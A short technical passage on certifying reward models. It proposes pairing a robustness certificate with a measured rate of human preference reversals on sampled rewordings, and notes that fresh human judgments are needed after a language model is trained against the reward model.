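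A developer could combine the two approaches by publishing a certificate with a measured rate of human disagreement inside its region. For example, the developer might report that the ranking stays the same under every change below a distance of 0.2, and that a panel reversed its preference on 12 of 300 rewordings drawn from that region by a stated procedure. That is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%. A second panel would have to judge the original pairs again to show how many of the 12 reversals were ordinary inconsistency. The 4% would apply only to rewordings drawn in the same way, so after training a language model against the reward model, the developer would need people to judge a new sample of the language model's outputs.
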